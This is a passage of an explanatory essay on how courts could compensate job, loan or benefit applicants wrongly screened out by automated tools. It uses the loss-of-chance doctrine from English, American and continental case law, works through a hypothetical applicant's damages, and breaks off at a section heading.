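# Valuing lost chances when an AI system wrongly excludes someone

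## What does a person lose when an AI system wrongly screens them out?

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before anyone makes a final decision. Employers use these tools to cut hundreds of job applications down to a shortlist, and lenders, landlords and public agencies use similar software on people applying for loans, tenancies or benefits. When a tool wrongly excludes someone, that person has often lost a chance at the job or flat rather than the job or flat itself, because another applicant might have got it anyway. The size of that chance depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the tool had not excluded them. Nobody can observe this, so anyone who wants to compensate the person has to estimate it.

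### The hiring funnel

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how automated recruitment usually works in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The employer's system searches each application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An application that scores below a set threshold may go no further, even if no recruiter has looked at it. Recruiters call the process a funnel because fewer people remain after each stage.

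*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of scoring. The software first parses a CV into structured facts, then turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It scores the applicant by measuring how close that vector is to the job description's vector, or by asking a large language model for a recommendation. It then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist, and human recruiters make the final choice.

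For compensation, it matters a great deal whether a wrongly rejected applicant would have reached an interview. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) analysed applications made through software from Ashby, a recruiting company. In early 2026, employers interviewed 4.7% of applicants for business roles and made offers to 10.4% of those they interviewed. For technical roles, the figures were 3.6% and 7.3%. An applicant for a business role therefore had about one chance in 200 of an offer when applying, and about one in ten on reaching the interview. This means that someone who would have reached the interview loses a chance about twenty times as large as that of an applicant picked at random. Gem, a rival vendor, reports a similar overall rate in its *Benchmarks Report 2026* (2026), with employers hiring 0.5% of applicants. Both companies use their own data, and the employers in it may not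 be typical.

### How a tool comes to remove the wrong person

A screening tool can be inaccurate without being unlawful. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) simulated screening on 1,000 pairs of CVs and jobs. A keyword filter let through only 45% of the qualified people, while software that compared meanings let through 92%. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team warned its own applicants of a "non-trivial probability" that the company's system would wrongly screen them out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026). But employers are generally free to use crude methods to choose among applicants, so a good candidate whom a filter wrongly rejects may have no legal claim. A claim needs some further wrong, and four kinds come up repeatedly.

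The simplest kind of error is wrong data. Punzi and colleagues describe CV parsing as still a hard task because people use so many different layouts and phrasings. A parser that misreads one date can turn eight years of experience into none. The error can also come from an earlier source, such as a credit file that mixes up two people with the same name. In these cases the counterfactual is fairly clear, because it is the result the same tool would give with the correct data.

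Scoring can also go wrong when the facts are right. Publicjobs, which recruits for Ireland's public sector, issued incorrect scores and rankings to more than 12,500 applicants, according to The Irish Times' *Recruitment blunder 'seemed avoidable' and likely to damage reputation, Publicjobs says* (2026). An error like this affects others in the pool, meaning everyone the employer considered, or should have considered, for the same places. An applicant with a correct score drops a rank whenever an error lifts someone else's score above theirs. Some tools also score inconsistently. In Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, testers fed identical CVs to the same algorithm and got different scores on different attempts. An applicant near the cut-off may therefore pass on one attempt and fail on another, even when the tool is working as usual.

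Unlawful discrimination is a separate matter, because the software may be working as designed. The best-known dispute involves the HR software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, won preliminary permission to bring an age discrimination claim on behalf of a group over Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", in the court's words, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In an earlier ruling, the court noted that Mobley received a rejection email late at night, less than an hour after he applied, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The timing is weak evidence of discrimination, though it suggests that no person read the application. In June 2026 Workday still had to face claims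 that its software unlawfully weeded out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The counterfactual in such a case is a decision free of the unlawful influence, which is much harder to construct than a rerun with a corrected date.

The last kind of wrong occurs when nobody carries out a human review that the law requires. ICO's *Introduction* explains that since 5 February 2026 UK law has let organisations make significant decisions by machine alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for handling personal data. In exchange, applicants can contest the result and ask for a person to review it. Many employers believe these rules do not apply to them because a manager clicks the final button. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who can see every candidate's answers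 and a red, amber or green score. The manager studies the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator considers that the software alone decided the red cases.

It is unclear how common this is. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers it contacted were probably making decisions by machine alone, but it had picked those 37 because they seemed likely to use such tools. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a survey by the CV-writing company MyPerfectResume, found that 65% of employers said AI rejects candidates before any human review. The ICO also cites a poll by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of UK recruiters automated rejections entirely. Neither figure deserves much weight alone, because both come from commercial polls and the questions differed.

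An applicant who misses out on a review loses only the chance that it would have led to the job. Suppose a careful reviewer would have sent one in five low scorers to an interview, and one in ten interviewees gets the job. A low scorer who misses the review then loses a 2% chance of the job.

### Three kinds of place

A "place" here means whatever a person applies for, whether that is a job, a promotion, a tenancy, a loan, a benefit or a course of treatment. How a place is allocated determines whether a person who is wrongly screened out has lost a chance that can be valued.

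Jobs and tenancies are competitive, and their number is fixed. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects the best-qualified household for a flat, another household moves in. Anyone estimating the loss has to consider how the rejected household compared with its rivals. The applicants' chances can't add up to more than the number of places.

In ordinary consumer credit, a lender that accepts everyone above a certain score has no fixed number of loans to hand out, so one person's approval takes nothing from anyone else. The chance that a wrongly rejected applicant would have been approved therefore depends only on their own case. If their correct score is well above the cut-off, that chance is close to 100%, and real doubt arises only near the cut-off or where a loan officer has discretion. If the applicant borrows elsewhere, the loss is the extra cost of that loan, not the sum borrowed. Someone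 who wanted $20,000 at 7% and had to borrow it at 11% pays about $800 more in interest in the first year.

A person can also lose an entitlement, which a rule fixes in advance. Suppose a benefit pays $300 a month to anyone with an income under $2,000, and the software reads an income of $1,400 as $14,000. With the right figure, the person certainly qualifies, so there is no chance to value. They should get $300 for every month missed, and a discount for uncertainty would underpay them. The person's actual income may be disputed, but that is a question of past fact, which courts settle one way or the other.

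A scheme's label does not settle whether it is competitive or applies a fixed rule. A hardship fund with a capped budget is competitive even if it looks like an entitlement, and so is a lender with a quota. Hiring also includes a few fixed rules. Some employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. ICO's *Key findings* reports that these are known in the trade as "kill questions". An applicant whose correct answer the system recorded wrongly would certainly have passed that stage, but passing would only have given them a place in the competition that follows.

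### Ana

Ana, an invented applicant, is one of 500 people who apply to an employer with 5 identical posts. The employer's screening tool passes 50 people to interview, and 5 of them get the posts. The tool wrongly leaves Ana out. The cause could be any of the four wrongs, and the example assumes only that without it she would have been one of the 50.

Since there are 5 posts to fill, the 50 interviewees' chances of being hired must add up to 5, so they average 10%, however unequal they are. These numbers are realistic. The ICO gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, which is the same ratio of applicants to posts, and Ana's 10% is close to Perry's figure for business roles. Her employer interviews a tenth of its applicants, though, which is unusually high, since most employers in Perry's data interview fewer than one in twenty.

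The post would have paid Ana $12,000 a year more than the work she is otherwise likely to find, and she would have kept that advantage for 3 years, so it was worth $36,000 to her. Using her full salary would overstate the post's value, because she will earn something in any case.

### Why the usual rule gives her nothing

To recover compensation, a claimant normally has to prove that the wrong caused the loss. Under the standard test, called but-for causation, a wrong caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. The claimant must show that this is more likely than not, the usual civil standard, which is known as the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. Showing that the defendant raised the risk of harm is not enough, as Pope (2018) teaches law students in *Medical Malpractice*.

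Ana cannot meet this test. With a 10% chance, she would probably have missed out on the post even if the tool had worked perfectly, so the law treats her as having lost nothing. An applicant with a 51% chance would recover the whole $36,000. Lawyers know this problem best from medical cases. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) starts with a patient who was already more likely than not to die when a doctor's negligence made things worse. If the patient dies, the family can never show that proper care would probably have saved the patient.

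The rule is even harsher in competitions. If 50 people are interviewed for 5 posts and their chances add up to 5, at most nine can have a chance above 50%, because ten such chances would add up to more than 5. The other 41 or more would lose their claims, however blatant the wrong.

The all-or-nothing rule makes sense for a court that wants each verdict to be as accurate as possible, but much less sense if the aim is for employers to pay for the harm their tools do. Ana either would have got the post or would not, so her true loss is either $36,000 or zero. An award of $3,600 is wrong in both cases, whereas an award of nothing is exactly right nine times out of ten. Awarding nothing also has a smaller average error, $3,600 compared with $6,480. But among people with the same chance, the rule's errors all go in the same direction. If ten employers each wrongly exclude one person in Ana's position,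 on average one of the ten has lost a post worth $36,000, and the ten together collect nothing. If each had a 60% chance instead, they would collect $360,000 for losses that average $216,000.

### A first figure, and what it leaves out

The alternative is the doctrine of loss of chance, which treats the chance itself as the thing lost. The award is usually the full value of the outcome multiplied by the probability of getting it. In his course reading notes, Pope (2018) gives the example of a patient who would receive $10,000 because negligence took away a 10% chance of avoiding a $100,000 injury. Courts accept the doctrine in some settings and refuse it in others. Under it, Ana would receive 10% of $36,000, or $3,600.

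That is a rough first figure, and it ignores a good deal:

- It takes for granted that Ana would have reached the interview. If a working tool would have passed her only half the time, her chance falls to 5% and the award to $1,800.
- Ten per cent is the average for the 50 interviewees, and Ana is one particular person. A strong candidate might have had a 40% chance, worth $14,400, and a weak one almost none.
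- People turn jobs down. Gem puts the share of offers that candidates accept at 82%, so filling 5 posts takes about six offers. If Ana was certain to say yes, her chance was nearer 12%, worth roughly $4,400.
- The same fault may have removed others. If 100 excluded applicants each claim a 10% chance, they are claiming ten posts between them, and there were only five.
- Money that arrives over 3 years is worth less than the same money today. At a discount rate of 4%, the $36,000 shrinks to about $33,300. Ana might also have left the post early, or been promoted out of it.
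- A pay gap does not measure pension contributions, training, distress or the extra months of searching.
- Other employers may use the same tool. If it made the same mistake about Ana each time, she lost more than one chance.

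## When do courts pay for a chance instead of demanding proof of the outcome?

Ana's $3,600 depends on finding a court willing to multiply the value of the outcome by her chance of getting it. Lawyers in common-law countries, whose law descends from England's, usually trace this practice to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a dispute over a beauty contest that worked much like a modern hiring round.

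In 1908 Hicks, a well-known actor and theatre manager, offered twelve women three-year acting engagements through a newspaper. About 6,000 women sent in photographs. Hicks or his committee cut these to about 300, newspaper readers voted, and Hicks was to see the 50 most popular and choose the winners. Chaplin topped the vote in her district. But the letter inviting her to meet Hicks went to her London address while she was working in Dundee, and it reached her on the day of the appointment, too late for her to attend. Hicks chose his twelve from the other 49. A jury awarded Chaplin £100.

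Hicks appealed, arguing that she should get only a token sum because nobody could know whether he would have picked her. The judges disagreed. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams put her average chance at about one in four, and held that a wrongdoer must pay even if the jury can do little better than guess the amount. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton compared her to a clerk whose employer breaks a promise to promote two out of every five clerks. The prizes paid £5, £4 or £3 a week for three years, so the average prize was worth £624, and twelve fiftieths of that is about £150. The £100 award looks reasonable against that figure, since Chaplin would have earned something in those years anyway.

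Chaplin had already got from the first 6,000 to the last 50, and Lord Justice Farwell thought the case would have been very different if she hadn't. Ana's employer also saw 50 people, but the screening tool removed her before that stage. She therefore has to prove that she would have reached the last 50, which Chaplin did not have to prove.

### The claimant's own choices and other people's

The modern English rule comes from a case about a takeover. In 1989 Allied Maples, a furniture and carpet retailer, bought shops and businesses from the Gillow Group for £26 million. To get four of the shops, it had to buy the company that held them, which was still liable for rent on other properties it had transferred to new tenants. When some of those tenants failed, the cost fell on Allied Maples. Gillow's solicitors had deleted a warranty that would have covered it, and Allied Maples' solicitors,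 Simmons & Simmons, had not explained the risk. But nobody could be sure that Gillow would have agreed to protection if Allied Maples had pressed for it.

In the Court of Appeal's *Allied Maples Group Ltd v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said that courts value a chance when the claimant's loss depends on what an independent third party would have done. The claimant need only show that the chance was "real or substantial", and the court then values it as a percentage. The claimant must still prove past facts, and what it would have done itself, on the balance of probabilities, and anything proved this way counts as certain. Allied Maples therefore had to prove that it would have asked the seller, Gillow, for protection, but not that Gillow would probably have agreed. Stuart-Smith declined to say how small a chance could be and still count.

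The rule about the claimant's own conduct can be strict. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), vibrating tools had damaged a retired miner's hands, and his solicitors settled his compensation claim for £11,600 without claiming extra for help with jobs such as gardening and decorating. Mr Perry sued them for the lost chance of that extra money, which he put at about £17,300. The trial judge found that he could still do these jobs without help, so he could not honestly have made the claim. The Court of Appeal awarded him £14,556.15, but the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision and he got nothing. Thomson's *Case Comment* (2019) explains that, in practice, the defendant is entitled to a full trial of what the claimant would have done, even though the court only estimates what other people would have done.

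An employer could therefore question Ana about whether her application was truthful and whether she would have come to the interview and taken the job. The rule can also help her. If she shows that she would probably have accepted an offer, the court treats her acceptance as certain, and her damages rise from $3,600 to $4,400.

### Why English patients get nothing

English judges have refused to extend the doctrine to medical negligence. As a boy, Stephen Hotson broke his hip falling out of a tree, and the hospital missed the fracture for five days. The joint was beyond repair. The trial judge found a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved it and awarded a quarter of the full damages. That chance was almost the same as Chaplin's, but in 1987 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overturned the award. The judges reasoned that whether the fall had left enough blood vessels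 intact to save the joint was a past fact, to be decided on the balance of probabilities, and that it probably hadn't.

The House of Lords considered a harder case in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless when it was cancer. The mistake delayed treatment by nine months and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The judges rejected his claim by three to two.

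Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, argued that a disease has definite causes even when doctors cannot find them, so a patient who can't prove the cause has failed to prove his case. He thought human decisions were different because the law treats people as free to choose. This distinction is not very convincing, since an interviewer's decision has causes too. Lord Hoffmann accepted that it was only part of the explanation. He said the different treatment of claimants and third parties looked arbitrary and rested on policy, and that most successful claims concerned money, where a chance resembles a lottery ticket that someone owns.

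Lord Nicholls, dissenting, pointed out that a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could get damages, while one whose chance fell from 40% to nothing could not. He would have awarded damages for any significant loss of a reasonable chance, as long as the doubt about the outcome came from the limits of medical knowledge and not from a disputed fact about the patient's condition.

### A rejection by software, then by people

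None of these cases involves software, so anyone applying them to Ana has to argue by analogy. She would probably have to prove part of her claim and have the rest valued as a chance, because a program made the first decision and people would have made the next.

At the screening stage, the court must decide whether a working tool would have passed Ana. If the employer used a fixed program with a fixed cut-off, then the program, the cut-off and her application already determined the answer that day, much like the state of the blood vessels in Hotson. A court would probably decide the question on the balance of probabilities. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that she would have passed, the court treats her as having passed and awards the full $3,600. If it is 40% likely, she gets nothing. Multiplying the chances at the two stages would instead give her $2,160 in the first case and $1,440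 in the second.

The interviewers' decision is a human choice, which points towards valuing a chance. *Spring v Guardian Assurance* supports this. A former employer had carelessly given a man a bad reference, and Lord Lowry said the man only had to show that he had lost a reasonable chance of the new job. Stuart-Smith agreed in *Allied Maples*.

Lord Hoffmann said that claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities what the defendant, or anyone the defendant is responsible for, would have done. Ana's interviewers work for the employer she is suing, so they are not third parties, and the employer could make a good argument that this rule applies to them. A court would probably still value her chance, because Hicks was the defendant in *Chaplin* and would have made the final choice himself, and the clerk in Fletcher Moulton's example was also suing his own employer. The problem would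 not arise if Ana sued the software supplier, because the employer would then be a third party.

Some screening faults are harder to classify. If the fault was a missing human review, a person should have decided at the first stage as well, so both stages look like chances. A tool that gives the same CV different scores on different attempts is harder still to classify, because there may be no single result that it "would have" produced.

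### The American cases

American courts have been most willing to award damages for lost chances in medical cases, where English courts refuse to. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the Washington Supreme Court allowed his family's claim to proceed. Justice Dore warned that refusing would give doctors "a blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance of survival was already below 50%.

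The best-known method of calculation comes from *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), in which a Massachusetts doctor failed to detect a man's stomach cancer. The state's highest court told juries to take five steps:

1. Work out the full damages for the death.
2. Find the patient's chance of survival before the negligence.
3. Find the chance of survival after it.
4. Subtract the second chance from the first.
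5. Multiply the full damages by the difference.

In the court's example, full damages for a death are $600,000 and the negligence cuts the chance of survival from 45% to 15%. The chance fell by 30 percentage points, so the family gets 30% of the full damages, or $180,000. Matsuyama himself had a 37.5% chance before the negligence, and his full damages were $875,000. The jury treated that whole chance as lost, so the damages for it were $328,125.

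States remain divided over the doctrine. A 2015 survey that Pressman cites found that 24 had adopted some version of it, 17 had rejected it, four had put off a decision and five had not considered it. Two of those five have since ruled. In 2020 North Carolina's highest court left the matter to the legislature, and Hawaii's decided that it could handle such cases under its existing test of whether negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Maryland's court confirmed in 2022 that it still rejected the doctrine. Pressman's own list of adopting states, published in April 2026, still has 24.

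These figures have little bearing on Ana's situation, because they count medical cases and *Matsuyama* is expressly limited to such cases. American decisions about contests and jobs are more useful for her. A Texas court held in 1917 that a competitor's chance of a prize could have value, and a federal appeals court suggested paying for a lost chance of promotion in *Doll v. Brown* (1996).

### Elsewhere in Europe

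French courts have paid for lost chances since 1889, when the highest civil court compensated a client whose lawyer had prevented him from filing an appeal in time. *Chances as Legally Protected Assets*, by Nuninga, Verheij and colleagues, compares the French approach with those of Belgium, the Netherlands and England. French courts now apply *perte de chance* (loss of a chance) very widely, including in medicine, and some French scholars think the courts have gone too far. These scholars accept that the owner of a horse injured just before a race should be compensated, since the horse never ran. They object to paying the family of a patient who died after being treated late, because the patient did run the risk and the outcome is known. On this view, Ana has a stronger claim than the patient's family, since the tool kept her from competing at all.

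Belgian courts have applied the doctrine to missed promotions, medical errors and bad professional advice. The claimant must have had a real chance and permanently lost it because of the wrong. Dutch courts adopted the doctrine only in the 1980s and 1990s, and German law does not use it.

The three countries that use it also demand much stronger proof in ordinary cases than England does. Nuninga and colleagues describe the standards as ranging from reasonable certainty to near-absolute certainty. A claimant who is 70% likely to be right about a past fact would win in full in England but could lose altogether in Belgium. Continental courts therefore have more reason than English ones to want an option between full compensation and none.

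### What the money is for

Courts justify these awards in two ways. Most American courts that accept the doctrine treat the lost chance itself as the injury. On this view, Ana lost something of value when the tool rejected her, and she can prove that to the usual standard, so the rules of proof don't have to change. The alternative is to treat the loss of the post as the injury, relax the standard of proof, and pay in proportion to the probability that the fault caused the loss. Pressman describes this second view as paying for a "chance of caused loss" rather than a "caused loss of chance".

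Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, argues that treating the chance as the injury would let too many people sue. A patient whose doctor halves his chance of survival has lost that half whether he lives or dies, so he could sue even after a full recovery. So could anyone whom a careless person had exposed to a risk that never caused harm.

The choice also changes the amount. Of 100 patients like the one in the Massachusetts court's example, 55 would have died without the negligence and 85 die with it, so the doctor has caused 30 deaths, worth $18 million in total. If each of the 85 families collects $180,000, they receive only $15.3 million. Subtraction gives the right total only if the 15 survivors are paid too, which Simons finds absurd. He would instead divide the added risk by the total risk of death. Each family would get 30/85 of $600,000, or about $211,800,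 and the total would be $18 million.

The two methods give Ana the same award because her exclusion left her with no chance at all. They differ when a tool lowers someone's score without removing them. Suppose a wrong score cuts a candidate's chance of being hired from 60% to 40%, and the candidate is then not hired. Subtraction gives 20% of the post's value, or $7,200 if the post is worth $36,000. Simons's method uses the risk of missing out, which rose from 40% to 60%. The fault accounts for a third of that 60% risk, so the award is a third of the post's value, or $12,000.

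Simons seems right about patients. In a contest, though, it makes more sense to treat the chance as the injury, because the claimant never got to compete, so there is no result to look back on. Nuninga and colleagues build their theory on this idea. They would allow compensation only where the claimant held a chance and the defendant took it away, and they don't think uncertainty about causes is enough on its own. Ana passes their test because she was in the applicant pool when the tool removed her.

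### Objections

Paying for lost chances could fill courts with speculative claims. The 500 people who applied with Ana had an average chance of 1%, worth $360, and few judges would want to hear hundreds of disputes of that size. The English requirement of a real or substantial chance would keep out most of these claims, but it might also exclude Ana's, since Lord Nicholls's examples of a reasonable prospect were a chance of one in three or one in four. On the other hand, Pressman notes that in 1998 Iowa's highest court let a jury consider a case in which the patient had at most a 10% chance of survival. A small chance also isn't necessarily speculative. Records of several hiring rounds might firmly establish a 10% chance, while a claimed 40% chance could be little more than a guess. Pressman would have courts ask whether the estimate is too speculative in the particular case.

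Many judges are more concerned that the doctrine has no natural stopping point. If a patient can recover damages for a lost chance, perhaps anyone exposed to a chemical or a faulty product can too. Lord Hoffmann thought Parliament should decide on so large a change, given its cost to insurers and the National Health Service. Pressman replies that the doctrine needs no stopping point, because the case for proportional payment applies to every kind of accident and injury. At present, an American woman whose contraceptive device raised her risk of pelvic disease from 3% to at most 5.7% gets no compensation, while a man whose flu vaccine multiplied his risk of a nerve disorder by about 3.4 gets full compensation. Pressman would partly compensate both.

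Simons prefers a narrow exception, relaxing the rule only where it would otherwise let a whole recurring class of wrongdoers escape liability. He points out that courts already do something similar when two people were careless and nobody can tell which one caused the harm. He is writing about medicine, but screening fits his description well because so few applicants in a competition have more than a 50% chance of winning.

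The most serious objection is that defendants will pay too much if weak claims get a percentage and strong claims still get 100%. Suppose a faulty tool excludes ten people from ten different competitions for posts worth $36,000 each. Five people had a 60% chance and five had a 40% chance, so on average they lost five posts between them, worth $180,000. The ordinary rule happens to award the right total here, but all of it goes to the five people with the 60% chance. Adding partial awards of $14,400 for the other five raises the total to $252,000, which is 40% too high. If everyone is paid in proportion to their chance, the first five get $21,600 each, the others get $14,400 each, and the total is $180,000 again.

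Pressman accepts that people with strong claims would receive smaller awards. He doesn't know whether claimants as a whole would receive more or less. English law already reduces awards in this way when a third party's decision is in doubt. In one case that Stuart-Smith relied on, a woman whose solicitors had let her claim expire received two thirds of its full value rather than all of it. Overpayment is therefore mainly a problem in systems that give partial awards for weak claims but full awards for strong ones.

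Gentry raises a different objection in *Damned Causation*, that courts put too much trust in the percentages themselves. A survival rate describes a group, which may include some people who were almost certain to recover and others who had no hope. She would first adjust the figure to fit the individual and then look for evidence that emerged after the harm, such as a tumour that grew unusually fast. She also rejects fixed cut-offs at 50%. One study found that driving 1% faster raises the risk of a crash by 2%. Under a 50% cut-off, a claimant would have to show that speeding doubled the risk, so a driver doing 90 miles an hour in a 70 zone could never be found to have caused a crash by speeding. The driver would have to reach 105 before a jury could consider it.

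Ana's 10% is the kind of average that Gentry distrusts. But nobody interviewed her, so there is unlikely to be much later evidence of how she would have done, and Gentry accepts proportional damages in such cases. Reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Simons warns that if the estimate is refined too far, experts might be unable to give any figure for so specific a person, and the jury would again have to choose between full damages and none.

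## How do courts put a percentage on a lost job or promotion?

Gentry complains that an average reveals little about one person. This is a practical problem in American employment discrimination cases, where judges have had to estimate how likely a particular employee was to get a particular post, often from limited evidence. Later courts have built on an opinion in a case about an electrician.

### The foreman's job

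In *Doll v. Brown* (Posner, 1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case of Charles Doll, who worked at a Veterans Administration hospital. In 1986 surgeons removed his larynx because of throat cancer, and afterwards he breathed through a hole in his throat. When dust from a fire extinguisher got into the wound and made it bleed, he asked his managers to keep him away from heavy dust. They made him a parts and tools attendant and left him in that job after he had healed. In March 1988 he applied to be foreman of the hospital's electricians, but the managers refused to consider him and promoted a colleague, Dennis Stein.

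The trial judge found that the hospital had broken the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids federal employers to discriminate against disabled people. He awarded Doll $61,508 in back pay (earnings lost up to the judgment), as if Doll would certainly have become foreman. The evidence favored Stein, the unit's number two. For 21 years the number two had always become foreman if he applied, and Stein had beaten Doll to the number two position before Doll fell ill. But Doll was the more experienced electrician and had worked as a foreman elsewhere, and the government never had the manager who chose Stein testify.

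Posner thought Doll would in all likelihood lose if the court had to decide whether he would have got the job. Posner suggested awarding damages for the lost chance instead. In his example, an employer with one job and five applicants discriminates against four equally qualified ones and hires the fifth. Four full awards would pay for the same job four times. Under the usual rule, though, the employer would owe nothing, because none of the four can show that they would probably have been hired. Posner would give each of them 25% of a full award.

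He insisted on discounting strong claims too, so that a 75% chance would bring 75% of the damages. He would reject claims for trivial chances but didn't name a minimum, which he called a detail.

Posner admitted that he could not say whether Doll's chance was 5%, 10% or 40%. He argued that juries already make equally rough estimates when they divide the blame for an accident, and judges accept the results. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a share of blame has no true value to check it against. A 20% chance of promotion is a claim about how often people like Doll succeed, so it can be checked against records and found wrong.

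The court sent the case back. If the government could prove that Doll had no more than a 20% chance, the trial judge could consider awarding 20% of the $61,508, or $12,301.60. But neither side had argued for this method, so Posner did not adopt it as law. He wrote that "we merely commend it to the consideration of bench and bar".

A trial judge in Illinois took up the suggestion, and the Seventh Circuit approved the result five years later. The case, *Bishop v. Gainer* (Evans, 2001), concerned one promotion in the Illinois State Police. The top-ranked candidate had taken a different post. The runner-up had been away from the district for years, so the trial judge put his chance at 25%. The judge gave the third-ranked officer 45% and the fourth 30%, so the three shares add up to one post. The judge used no formula, and Evans conceded that the approach "involves more art than science".

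In the same case, some 5,000 people had also won a ruling that the police discriminated in their written entrance exam, the first of seven hiring steps. Evans upheld the refusal to give them back pay as a group because passing one step would have left most of them far from a job, but he left individual claims open. Ana's employer could make the same argument, but she had only one stage left to pass, and a tenth of the people who reached it were hired.

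### What the Chicago juries got wrong

In *Biondo v. Chicago* (2004), the Seventh Circuit reviewed verdicts from juries that had not taken percentages seriously enough. Black and Hispanic firefighters made up 29% of those who took Chicago's 1986 exam for promotion to lieutenant, but only 12% of the top 300. The fire department responded by promoting from two lists, so some white candidates waited longer for promotion or lost out to people with lower scores. Nineteen of them went to trial on damages. The juries had to estimate each man's chance of rising to captain, and then to battalion chief, if there had been no discrimination.

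They put the chance of promotion to captain at 100% for nearly everyone who was not already a captain. Fifteen of the 19 had become lieutenants, and nine of those had tried for a higher rank and failed. They gave one man a 90% chance of becoming a captain and a 100% chance of becoming a battalion chief, although only captains can become battalion chiefs. They gave another man, who was already a captain, no chance of becoming one.

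The appeals court replaced these estimates with promotion rates. Of 132 lieutenants who had missed promotion after the 1992 captain's exam and tried again in 1998, 29 (22%) succeeded. Counting first and second attempts together, the court estimated that about 33% of lieutenants who take the exam become captains. About 41% of captains later become battalion chiefs, so a lieutenant who takes the exam has about a 14% chance of becoming one (33% of 41%). Each of the 13 men who had stopped short of captain would receive the full value of a timely promotion to lieutenant, plus 33% of the extra value of being a captain. Ten of them could also receive about 14% of the benefits of being a battalion chief.

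Applying the same rate to the whole group gives a different total. A third of 19 is about six captaincies, and six of the men had already become captains, three through the exam and three by other routes. The group had therefore lost no captaincies, or at most three if promotions by other routes are not counted. Awards of 33% to the other 13 men add up to more than four captaincies. The court allowed these awards because the city was willing to treat the 19 men as a sample of a larger number of victims.

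The later careers of the 25 firefighters who ranked just above the plaintiffs, and so became lieutenants, would have shown what a timely promotion was worth, but nobody presented that evidence. The plaintiffs instead called relatives to testify about how hard they had studied. The court pointed out that their rivals had studied hard too, and treated the plaintiffs as average lieutenants, the most favourable assumption the evidence allowed. That may have been generous to men who had finished outside the top hundred. If Ana's correct score would have been near the cut-off, her closest comparison would be the applicants who scored just above it, but the employer has that list and she does not.

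Courts will accept a rough estimate, but they want some evidence for it. Posner (2009), in *Milam v. Dominick's Finer Foods*, rejected a claim by six grocery clerks who said they lost the chance to take over a junior colleague's hours. He compared their claim with a roulette bet on red that is cut short when the casino collapses. The gambler has lost an 18 in 37 chance of $2,000, worth about $973. The clerks' lawyer had the records of everyone's hours but calculated nothing from them, so the court could not attach a probability to the loss.

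The *Biondo* court also remarked that multiplying the value by the chance may overcompensate, because most people prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average value. If Ana would be just as happy with $3,000 in hand as with a one-in-ten chance of $36,000, then on that view $3,000 would fully compensate her. The court ignored the point because neither side had raised it. Courts have a good reason to keep ignoring it. Ten employers who each wrongly excluded someone like Ana would together pay $30,000 for an average loss of $36,000, saving money because their victims dislike risk.

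### Who has to prove the chance?

Claimants normally have to prove their own losses, but American discrimination law reverses this once a court has found that the employer discriminated. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Teamsters v. United States*, quoted in *Smith v. City of Boston* (Young, 2020). A rejected applicant need only show that they applied unsuccessfully and might have been a victim. The employer must then prove that it turned them down for a lawful reason.

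The Supreme Court gave three justifications for the presumption. Proof of a discriminatory pattern makes it more likely that any one rejection was part of it, the employer is by then a proven wrongdoer, and the employer is best placed to explain its own decisions. Young applied the presumption to a police promotion exam that disadvantaged minority candidates and was not sufficiently related to the job. The third justification applies especially well to screening tools, because a rejected applicant rarely sees the scores or the threshold.

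Boston relied on a footnote in a 2016 appeals court decision that would have required each officer to show they would probably have won promotion under a fairer test. Young held that the footnote was not binding and conflicted with *Teamsters*. The two sides had already agreed on the percentage, 36.26%, the promotion rate for the disputed exam. Without the presumption, an officer with that chance would have received nothing.

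Judges also disagree about how strong the employer's proof must be. Some appeals courts, including the Seventh Circuit when it decided *Doll*, required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities, but others did not. Posner applied the higher standard because the government had not challenged it, but he doubted that it was justified. He argued that the employer's control of the evidence is a reason to make it produce that evidence, not to make it lose when the evidence is evenly balanced or even somewhat in its favour.

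The standard matters even when a court awards a percentage, because in *Doll* the government had to prove that the chance was no higher than 20%. An employer who must prove a ceiling will tend to pay for the highest chance it can't rule out rather than the most likely one. Suppose the best estimate of Ana's chance is 10%, but thin evidence leaves 25% as a reasonable possibility. Her award could then approach $9,000 instead of $3,600. An employer can narrow that range with good records, but not if it has deleted them.

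*Biondo* is in some tension with this rule because the court put the burden of proof on the firefighters. The two decisions may be compatible if the employer has to disprove the first lost promotion and the claimant has to prove the ones that might have followed, though the court did not make that distinction.

### Back pay, front pay and when they stop

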